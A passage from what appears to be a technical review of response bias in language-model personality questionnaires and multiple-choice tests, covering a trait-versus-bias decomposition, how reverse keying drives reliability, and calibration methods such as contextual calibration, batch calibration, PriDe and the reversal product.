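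Of the five base models that Song and colleagues highlight, four always chose "Very Accurate" and the fifth almost always chose "Very Inaccurate" when the prompt had no letters. If the fifth had been perfectly constant, the group's alpha would have been about 0.95 on the neuroticism items, nearly two thirds of which are forward-keyed. It would have been about −1 on the conscientiousness items, which are split almost evenly between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed. The models would have answered both sets the same way, so the difference comes entirely from the keying.

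### Separating trait from bias in 56 models

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested whether this happens in practice. They compared large samples of people with 56 models that they describe as instruction-tuned: 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary ones. They used 29 instruments, their term for scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five came from a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, and 24 came from a set of risk-taking tests that included both questionnaires and choices between gambles.

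In the main condition, each item appeared in a fresh conversation. For the open models, software allowed only valid answers and took the most probable one. The researchers described the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait therefore pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them the same way.

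Let $\bar R_f$ and $\bar R_r$ be the average answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items before recoding. Half their difference isolates the trait and half their sum isolates the bias:

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{\bar R_f - \bar R_r}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{\bar R_f + \bar R_r}{2} - m$$

If a model always answers 5 on a five-step scale, both averages are 5 and the midpoint is 3. The estimated trait is $3 + (5-5)/2 = 3$, exactly average, and the estimated bias is $(5+5)/2 - 3 = 2$, the largest possible.

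| Answers | Forward average | Reverse average | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Always 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 on forward items, 1 on reverse items | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 on forward items, 3 on reverse items | 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 |

The repeated answer goes undetected in the third row, where a model that always chooses the midpoint looks like an unbiased respondent with an average trait level. The balanced agreement index also misses this case.

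The same reasoning gives a test for a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, and the two correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation is positive. Under the model's assumptions, the correlation $\rho$ converts directly into the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

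Here $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_\theta^2$ are the variances of bias and trait across respondents. The researchers had personality data from 20,993 people for comparison.

| Trait | Correlation, 56 models | Correlation without five constant models | Correlation, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
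| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, depending on the trait, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Without the five models that gave one answer to every item, the bias share for models is still about 78% to 87%, so those five do not explain the result.

These percentages describe how models differ from one another, not what makes up any one model's answers. If all the models had nearly the same trait level, even a modest bias would account for most of the differences. The trait and bias estimates are also linked, because every answer must fall between 1 and 5. A model with a bias of +2 must have an estimated trait of exactly 3, and strong biases push trait estimates towards the middle. The equation ignores this limit. Neither point justifies the usual reading of a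 model's profile, though, because comparing models' scores is only meaningful if the differences reflect the trait.

Some of the 56 models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the bias was not simply acquiescence, a tendency to endorse whatever a question asserts. Acquiescence is the best-known response bias in people, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for its size. Meyer and colleagues argue that the two-sided pattern in the models doesn't look like a product of post-training, which would be more likely to make models uniformly agreeable. If they are right, base models should show it too, but Meyer and colleagues set out to test only post-trained models and list base models as future work.

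### The five constant models

The five models that gave the same number to all 300 personality items were TildeOpen-30b, SmolLM3-3B, an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model and the post-trained 1-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. Three of the five have 3 billion parameters or fewer, which suggests that this behavior is more common in small models. Yet across the 46 open models, the size of the bias correlated only weakly with the logarithm of the parameter count. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 depending on the trait, and none was statistically significant.

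With a sample of 46, the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.25 runs from about −0.50 to +0.04, so a larger effect can't be excluded. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones on all five traits, but the difference was significant only for agreeableness and neuroticism. The results fit a gradual decline in bias as capability increases, with wide variation between models of the same size.

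TildeOpen-30b doesn't seem to belong in a study of post-trained models. Its developer's model card, *TildeOpen 30b*, describes it as a base model "not yet adapted to follow instructions". *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) also evaluates it as a base model, and a European supercomputing programme lists instruction tuning as a separate, later project (EuroHPC JU's *TildeLM Instruct*). Unless Meyer and colleagues used another version under the same name, one of their five constant responders was a base model. This hardly affects their conclusions, because it is already excluded from the correlations that leave out those five models.

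This 30-billion-parameter base model is a useful case because it collapsed on one kind of test and not on another. Bergmanis and colleagues report that it answered 84.7% of four-option reading questions correctly after five solved examples. If the correct answers were spread evenly over the four positions, it can't have chosen any position more than about 40% of the time. On the personality items, it gave the same number 300 times. Its size and its ability to answer multiple-choice questions were therefore not enough to make it respond to the questionnaire statements. The reading test had solved examples and a passage that contained the answer, and the personality test had neither, so either difference could explain the collapse.

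### How keying determines reliability

Meyer and colleagues then computed the average correlation between items for each of the 29 instruments, treating the models as respondents. Some instruments had no reverse-keyed items, and in others half the items were reverse-keyed. For a choice between gambles, the equivalent of reverse keying is to make the risky gamble option A on some problems and option B on others. A model that always answers B looks risk-seeking if the risky gamble is always option B, but neutral if it is option B on half the problems.

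The larger an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items, the lower the average correlation between its items. Across instruments, this relationship had a correlation of −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which a psychologist would normally take as good evidence of a single trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero and alpha was negative, reaching −0.52 on one of the behavioural tasks.

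This closely resembles what constant responders would produce. For long instruments spread evenly from no reverse-keyed items to half reverse-keyed, the formula for constant answers implies a correlation of about −0.97. The models' average correlation on mostly forward-keyed instruments was 0.61, not nearer to 1, because not all the models were constant. People were less consistent than the models on those instruments and more consistent on the balanced ones, as expected if their answers followed a trait more than a bias.

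The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten test conditions. The researchers varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether they read its answer from generated text or from probabilities, and whether they reversed the answer scale. Splitting the models at 7.5 billion parameters changed the correlation by at most 0.09. Difficulty with the word "not" can't explain the correlation either, because removing the reverse-keyed personality items that contained a negation changed the correlations between forward and reverse averages by only −0.03 to +0.08.

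A model's profile can depend on which items the evaluator includes. A model that always answers 5 gets the highest possible trait score from the forward-keyed items and the lowest from the reverse-keyed ones. Most models were less extreme, but the scores of all 56 shifted more between the two sets of items than the average person's did. The bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality ones. Meyer and colleagues suggest that training text may contain more about personality tests than about risk instruments, so a model's consistency on a well-known personality questionnaire may not carry over to less familiar ones.

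### The case that a model's personality can be measured

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, argued that researchers could use human questionnaires as diagnostic tools for language models, because models acquire something like traits from the people who wrote their training text. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, made the most thorough attempt to justify this approach. They tested 18 models and required evidence of validity (that a test measures what it is supposed to measure) as well as reliability.

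The respondents were different prompts to the same model. Each of the 1,250 versions of a questionnaire combined one of 50 short self-descriptions, with details such as a job or a favourite food, with an instruction and an answer format. The recorded answer was the option to which the model gave the highest probability. Alpha here measures whether the prompts that raise a model's answer to one extraversion item also raise its answers to the others.

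The base model PaLM 62B had poor alphas, ranging from −0.55 to 0.67, while its instruction-tuned counterpart, Flan-PaLM 62B, had alphas from 0.84 to 0.96. Yet the base model's omega, a related reliability statistic, was 1.00. Omega estimates how much of the variation in a total score comes from a common factor. A bias that moved every answer together could be that factor, so a perfect omega is not evidence of a trait.

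Flan-PaLM's results are much harder to explain by a repeated answer. The 300-item questionnaire has 60 items per trait, and between 40% and 60% of them are reverse-keyed. If a model gave the same answer to every item within a prompt and only changed that answer between prompts, alpha on such a scale could be at most 0.59, well below Flan-PaLM's 0.84. Flan-PaLM must therefore have treated forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items differently.

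Serapio-García and colleagues also gave every model a second Big Five questionnaire and correlated the scores. Agreement between two tests of the same trait is called convergent validity, and constant answers can create a false appearance of it. A constant responder's trait score depends only on the number it repeats and on the keying, so if most extraversion items are forward-keyed in both questionnaires, the two extraversion scores correlate perfectly. But scores for different traits would then correlate just as strongly, positively or negatively. The researchers guarded against this by requiring correlations between matching traits to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average, a difference that would be 0 for constant responders.

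Some models met all of the standards under some prompts, and the evidence was stronger for larger and post-trained models. This shows that a capable model can adjust its answers coherently when the prompt changes. It doesn't contradict the finding by Meyer and colleagues that models in their default state differ from one another mostly in response bias, because that finding compares different models rather than one model under different prompts. Coherent adjustment supports the claim that a model can portray a personality, but it is weaker evidence that the model has one of its own.

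A stronger claim would need self-ratings that predict behaviour. Serapio-García and colleagues found that prompting a model towards a trait also changed the social media posts it wrote. Han and colleagues found that such prompts had less effect on tasks less like self-description. A prompt to be agreeable sharply raised models' agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on how readily they gave in to a user's opinion. Without such prompts, only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

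One possible reason is that human questionnaires cover the wrong topics. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about habits that vary between language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times at a temperature of 1. The answers yielded five factors, each with an alpha of at least 0.93, and the models' scores correlated at 0.965 or higher across runs.

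Total collapse can't explain these figures, because every model varied its answer to every item over the 30 runs. A milder bias might have contributed to the alphas. Contreras reverse-keyed about half of the rating items, but before scoring aligned each item by how it had moved with the factor, not by its intended direction. If a bias had made opposed items rise together, this step would have counted them as agreeing.

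Contreras then compared the self-ratings with 2,500 free-form replies to ordinary requests. People rated a sample of the replies, and other language models rated all of them. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, so the models did differ in ways that observers could recognise. The self-ratings correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, but with 25 models even that figure was compatible with zero. For caution, the trait people rated most consistently, it was −0.14. Even with no collapsed models among the respondents, a questionnaire can thus have excellent retest stability and a high alpha but still be a poor measure of how the models behave.

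## What corrections can and cannot recover

Most corrections for collapse estimate the model's preference for particular options and remove it from the scores. They don't add any information about the question's content, so they can recover an answer only if the model's probabilities already contained one. Other remedies change the prompt, the way the answer is read from the model, or the model itself, and may also change what the test measures.

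### Dividing by the answer to a content-free prompt

Zhao and colleagues corrected GPT-3's answers with a method they call contextual calibration. The evaluator first measures each answer's probability when a content-free string, such as "N/A", replaces the question. For each real question, the evaluator divides each answer's probability by this baseline and picks the answer with the largest result. The researchers averaged the baseline over "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a missing word so that it would depend less on any one string.

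In the film-review example, the model gave Positive 61.8% when the input was "N/A". If it gives a real review 60% Positive and 40% Negative, dividing by the "N/A" probabilities yields 0.97 for Positive and 1.05 for Negative, so the recorded answer becomes Negative. The method in effect moves the cut-off for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. It raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points, depending on the task.

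Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms, so the method removes $b_i$ from the two-part score if the content-free prompt measures it accurately. In the earlier invented example, the model adds 1.2 to the score for A on every question and 0.8 to the score for the correct option. With the question blank, A gets a probability of 0.525 and each other letter gets 0.158. The table shows the probabilities for real questions after dividing by these figures.

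| Correct letter | A | B | C | D | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.35 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | A | A |
| B | 0.84 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | A | B |
| C | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.86 | 0.84 | A | C |
| D | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.86 | A | D |

Accuracy rises from 25% to 100%, without any change to the model.

Suppose that the content signal is 0. The model then gives A a probability of 0.525 and each other letter 0.158 on every question, and dividing gives exactly 1 for all four. If the software breaks ties in alphabetical order, it still records A every time. If it breaks them at random, or if rounding errors break them, the answers spread evenly over the letters. Expected accuracy is 25% either way. With random tie-breaking, the modal share and entropy would make the correction look successful, although it had only replaced a constant answer with random guesses.

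### When the content-free estimate misleads

"N/A" may not be a neutral input to a model. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that correcting the 6-billion-parameter base model GPT-J with "N/A" pushed its answers on sentiment tasks towards Positive. This is probably because "N/A" reads as slightly negative, so dividing by the label probabilities it produces overcorrects. Replacing it with a single random English word improved the results overall.

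A neutral string also can't reveal a preference that comes from the subject matter. In a test of detecting hate speech in tweets, GPT-J favoured neither label when the input was random English words. When the input was random words from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two labels were almost equally common in the data. The researchers therefore proposed domain-context calibration, which estimates the preference from 20 strings of random words taken from the test texts.

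The two corrections were compared on three tweet tasks using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives every label equal weight. The results below are for prompts without solved examples.

| Base model | Uncorrected | Corrected with "N/A" | Corrected with words from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-3 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |

The "N/A" correction made both models much worse than leaving their answers alone.

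Tasks that compare two texts cause a further problem. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 on judging whether a sentence contained the answer to a question. When "N/A" replaced both texts, they matched, and the model leaned towards saying that they were related. Lettered exam questions have a similar problem. If the evaluator blanks only the question, the model may still favour one of the option texts, and this distorts the estimate of its preference for a letter.

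In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) ran the broadest test, covering 279 tasks and ten models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, half of them base models. Correcting with content-free strings improved accuracy little or not at all, and it made the bias substantially worse in post-trained models and sometimes worse in base models. Correcting with words from the test helped more, especially when models were given few or no solved examples, but it mostly failed to help post-trained models given eight or more examples. Only 18 of the tasks used interchangeable labels such as letters, so these results mainly concern preferences for particular words.

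### Estimating the preference from real questions

Batch calibration, which Zhou and colleagues proposed, uses real items instead of artificial inputs. The evaluator averages each answer's log-probability over a batch of items, then subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on each item. This requires no labels or extra runs of the model.

In the invented example, each letter is correct on a quarter of the questions, so content adds 0.2 to every letter's average score. The average is 1.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the other letters. The difference of 1.2 equals the model's preference for A, so the correction again gives 100% accuracy.

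Subtracting each option's average score depends on the right answers being evenly spread across the options. Suppose A is correct on every question, and a model always scores it 2.0 and the other options 0. Subtracting the averages would turn this perfect result into a tie on every question. On a questionnaire where most statements deserve agreement, the correction would push some sensible answers towards disagreement. Rotating the options in an exam spreads the correct answers evenly across the letters, but this can't change how many questionnaire statements deserve agreement.

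PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, builds this rotation into the estimate. The evaluator takes a small sample of questions, often 5%, and runs each one in all $k$ rotations of its options. For letter $i$, the estimate from one question is the average

$$\hat b_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k} \log P_r(i)$$

where $P_r(i)$ is the probability of letter $i$ in rotation $r$. Every option text has appeared beside every letter once, so content contributes the same total to each letter's average. The differences between the averages must therefore come from the letters or their positions. The evaluator converts the averages into probabilities, averages those over the sampled questions, and divides the letter probabilities on all remaining questions by the result.

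In the invented example, one question is enough to estimate the model's bias toward A. Across the question's four rotations, A's scores average 1.4 (2.0, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2) and B's average 0.2 (0.8, 0, 0 and 0). With four options and a 5% sample, the procedure needs only 15% more runs than the ordinary test.

Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and that the new answer had usually been the model's second choice. More answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Using an estimate of the model's bias from a very different subject could slightly lower accuracy, so they recommend estimating it again from a new sample of questions when the subject changes.

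PriDe can't correct a model that collapses onto a particular wording. If a model favours "Very Accurate" whichever letter is beside it, PriDe treats that preference as a response to the option's content and leaves it in place. Calibrating with a content-free prompt or a batch average could remove the preference, subject to the problems described above.

### Combining several orders

An evaluator can also run each question with its options in several orders and combine the results. The simplest version averages each option text's probability over all $k$ rotations and picks the text with the highest average. In the invented example, the correct text averages 0.40 and each wrong text 0.20, so accuracy is again 100%. This takes $k$ runs per question, or $k!$ if the evaluator uses every possible order.

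The correction should average the probabilities rather than count the picked answers. The model in the example picks A in every rotation, so each of the four texts gets one vote and they tie. Choi and colleagues found that voting over all orders improved accuracy in four post-trained models, but these models were not fully collapsed.

Averaging can't create a signal, either. It left the base models in the census study with almost uniform answers.

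The reversal product needs only two runs per question. The evaluator lists the options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities each option receives, and picks the option with the largest product. Reversing the order moves the option at A to D and the option at B to C. Multiplying the probabilities adds their scores, so each option's total includes the model's preferences for both letters it was listed under.

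Adding a model's scores from the original and reversed option orders removes only some letter preferences, as Ok and colleagues proved. A preference that falls in equal steps from A to D cancels, because every answer text receives the same total from it across the two orders. A preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains, because reversal swaps A with D and B with C. A preference for A alone combines both kinds, so only part of it cancels.

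In the invented example, the texts at A and D each receive 1.2, the texts at B and C receive nothing, and the correct text gains 0.8 twice, for a total of 1.6. This is more than 1.2, so the correct text always scores highest. If the signal were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the correct text would gain only 1.0 in total, and the model would be right only when that text started at A or D, which is half the time. PriDe would still reach 100% accuracy.

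The researchers confirmed the pattern by adding known preferences to real models' scores on MMLU. A front-to-back preference changed none of the reversal product's answers, while a preference for the outer letters remained almost in full. PriDe largely removed every preference they added. About half of the unevenness in the models' own letter preferences remained after reversal.

### A comparison of the corrections

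Ok and colleagues then compared the methods on the same questions, using their 41 models and the tests with at least three options. They estimated letter preferences from 5% of the questions and measured the results on the rest. In the table, the changes in flip rate and skew are geometric averages. The accuracy range is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across versions of a test that each put every correct answer under a single letter. A question counts as a stable wrong answer if the model chooses the same wrong text in every rotation.

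| Correction | Flip rate | Positional skew | Accuracy range | Accuracy | Stable wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | No change | −32% | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Batch calibration | −3% | −39% | 8.2 points | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

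PriDe and batch calibration mainly change which letters the unstable answers fall on and hardly reduce the number of unstable answers. With PriDe, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping, but another 2.7% started. Removing the letter preference exactly would end the flips if the preference were the same for every question and the model's assessment of the content didn't depend on option order. Most flips remain, so the estimate of the preference was inexact or real models break these assumptions. The study does not separate these two explanations.

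The half-point gain in accuracy is small but probably not due to chance. When the researchers assigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters, the same division lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

The reversal product makes answers much more stable, but stable wrong answers increase by more than twice as much as accuracy. When a question's answer stopped flipping, it settled on a wrong option about two times in five. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option's text more often than any other across the option orders. The method mostly strengthens the model's existing preferences, so a lower flip rate alone is not evidence of knowledge.

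These averages combine base and post-trained models, many of them far from collapse. A collapsed model could gain much more than half a point if its letter probabilities still carried a strong signal about the right answer. The letter probabilities of the 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues contained almost no information about the right answer, so a model like those would gain next to nothing.

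### Solved examples in the prompt

Solved examples suit base models, which are trained to continue patterns in text. Reif and Schwartz measured bias by RSD, the relative version of RStd. With two examples or none, base models scored around 0.9. Eight examples lowered the score of their Llama 2 models to roughly 0.4, and more examples helped little.

The choice of examples strongly affects bias. The researchers gave the base model Llama-2-7B five different sets of eight examples for each task. The average RSD was 0.35 with the least biased set for each task and 1.10 with the most biased. An uneven mix of answers in the examples was less harmful than the GPT-3 results suggest. On tasks with two possible answers, bias rose noticeably only when at most one of the eight examples had the rarer answer.

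Reif and Schwartz also used the examples to estimate the preference. Their leave-one-out calibration asks the model to answer each example with only the other examples in the prompt. The evaluator averages the resulting probabilities within each group of examples that share a correct answer, then averages across the groups so that a common answer doesn't dominate. Dividing by the result reduced bias and improved performance far more than the content-free methods when there were 8 or 16 examples, but considerable bias remained on some tasks.

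Solved examples don't help every model. When Choi and colleagues gave models three reorderings of a single solved question as examples, accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 52.3% to 62.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but fell from 43.9% to 39.9% for the fine-tuned model Bloomz.

On an exam, solved examples mainly teach the model the format, so the score still reflects knowledge. On an opinion survey or personality questionnaire, every solved example must contain an opinion or a self-description, and the model may copy it. An evaluator could instead use factual statements with the same answer scale, though recency and majority-label bias would remain.

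### Scoring the option text

The text readout also suits base models because it scores text continuations and doesn't require symbol binding. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) chose it for this reason in *From Retrieval to Weights*, which tests whether a small model trained on the web pages a person had visited would answer 36 German general-knowledge questions as that person did. For each of 150 people, they trained a separate adapter (a set of additional weights) for Qwen3-0.6B. Because the training used ordinary running text, they could not assume that the resulting models would follow instructions. The name Qwen3-0.6B normally refers to a post-trained model, but further training on raw text can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions.

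On a small set of questions in which every option appeared equally often in every position, the adapted models scored at chance with the letter readout. With the text readout, they got 70% to 72% right, compared with 50% for the original model, so they had knowledge that the letter readout did not show.

The text readout also produced a misleading result. When the researchers divided each option's score by its length, the model chose the person's own answer on 27.1% of questions without the adapters and 32.1% with them. They then subtracted the score each option received when it followed only the word "Antwort:" (German for "Answer:"). The shares became 33.7% without the adapters and 32.9% with them, which was not a significant difference. The apparent gain had come from a preference for generic option texts.

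The text readout thus replaces a preference for certain letters with one for certain wordings. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, the usual adjustments for wording can be ineffective or reduce accuracy in some models. On agreement scales, the preference for one wording can determine every answer, as it did in Song and colleagues' base models.

### Reading a written answer

For post-trained models, the evaluator can read the model's reply instead of its letter probabilities. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on MMLU. They instructed four models to reply with a single letter and trained a classifier to identify the chosen option in each reply. The table shows how often the most probable first letter differed from the written choice.

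| Post-trained model | Disagreement | Accuracy, letter probabilities | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

In the two models whose written answer differed from their most probable letter more than half the time, the written answers were less biased towards particular letters than the PriDe-corrected letter probabilities. Much of the bias in these models came from taking the answer from the wrong place in the reply. Gemma, for example, usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", so its first token was not a choice.

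Scoring written answers rarely suits base models. Wang and colleagues note that these models follow instructions poorly, which makes their text hard to interpret as an answer. Discarding the unusable replies would base the score only on the questions that happened to produce usable ones. Written answers also measure more than letter probabilities do, since a post-trained model can refuse to answer or reject all the options.

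### Training on the format

Training can teach a base model to use the answer format. Reif and Schwartz trained small adapters for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 16 examples per task. This improved performance far more than the content-free corrections did, and it made accuracy more even across the answers. But the average probabilities of the answers became less even, so a preference remained.

Training on practice questions changes the model that the evaluator set out to test. For knowledge questions, this may be acceptable if the practice questions come from other subjects and the evaluator trains every model in the same way. The score then measures what a model can express after a fixed amount of practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt compared older and newer base models this way. Practice on questions from the same benchmark makes it harder to tell whether the model learned the format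 or the material.

The risk is greater for tests of values and personality, because training on answered opinion questions could give the model the opinions that the evaluator wants to measure. Factual practice questions are safer, but their right answers still have to be balanced across the letters or scale points. Otherwise the training creates a new preference for certain letters or points.

### Correcting the score or declining to report it

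Whether to correct for a letter preference depends partly on what the score is for. Correction is reasonable when comparing what models learned from different datasets, because the preference has nothing to do with the data's quality. But the uncorrected answers are the relevant ones for predicting how a system will behave when software reads its letters, because a system that always returns A will still do so in use.

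A corrected exam score is worth reporting if it beats both guessing and the best constant answer on questions that the evaluator did not use to choose the correction. If the evaluator tries many corrections and keeps the one that scores best on the same questions, the gain may be noise. On 100 four-option questions, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the best of ten independent attempts would average nearly 32% rather than 25%. Different corrections of the same answers are not independent, so the inflation would be smaller, but it would still favour the model on which the evaluator tried the most corrections.

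Corrections to questionnaire answers need stricter checks, because there is no answer key to show whether they worked. At a minimum, the corrected answers should stay the same when the options change order, and should differ between statements with opposite meanings. When Song and colleagues calibrated their base models, the answers became varied, but in most models they depended on the order of the options. Reporting a personality profile from those answers would have been worse than reporting the original collapse, because the collapse was easy to recognise.

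Liu and colleagues declined to interpret their base models' survey answers. That was sound for the recorded choices, since an almost constant answer reveals almost nothing about values. The full probabilities may still have contained a weak signal, which they could have tested for by rotating the answer options and using a content-free prompt. Evaluators who don't report a score should still publish the answer counts and the results of any such tests, so that readers can tell whether a model failed to give a usable answer or was never tested.
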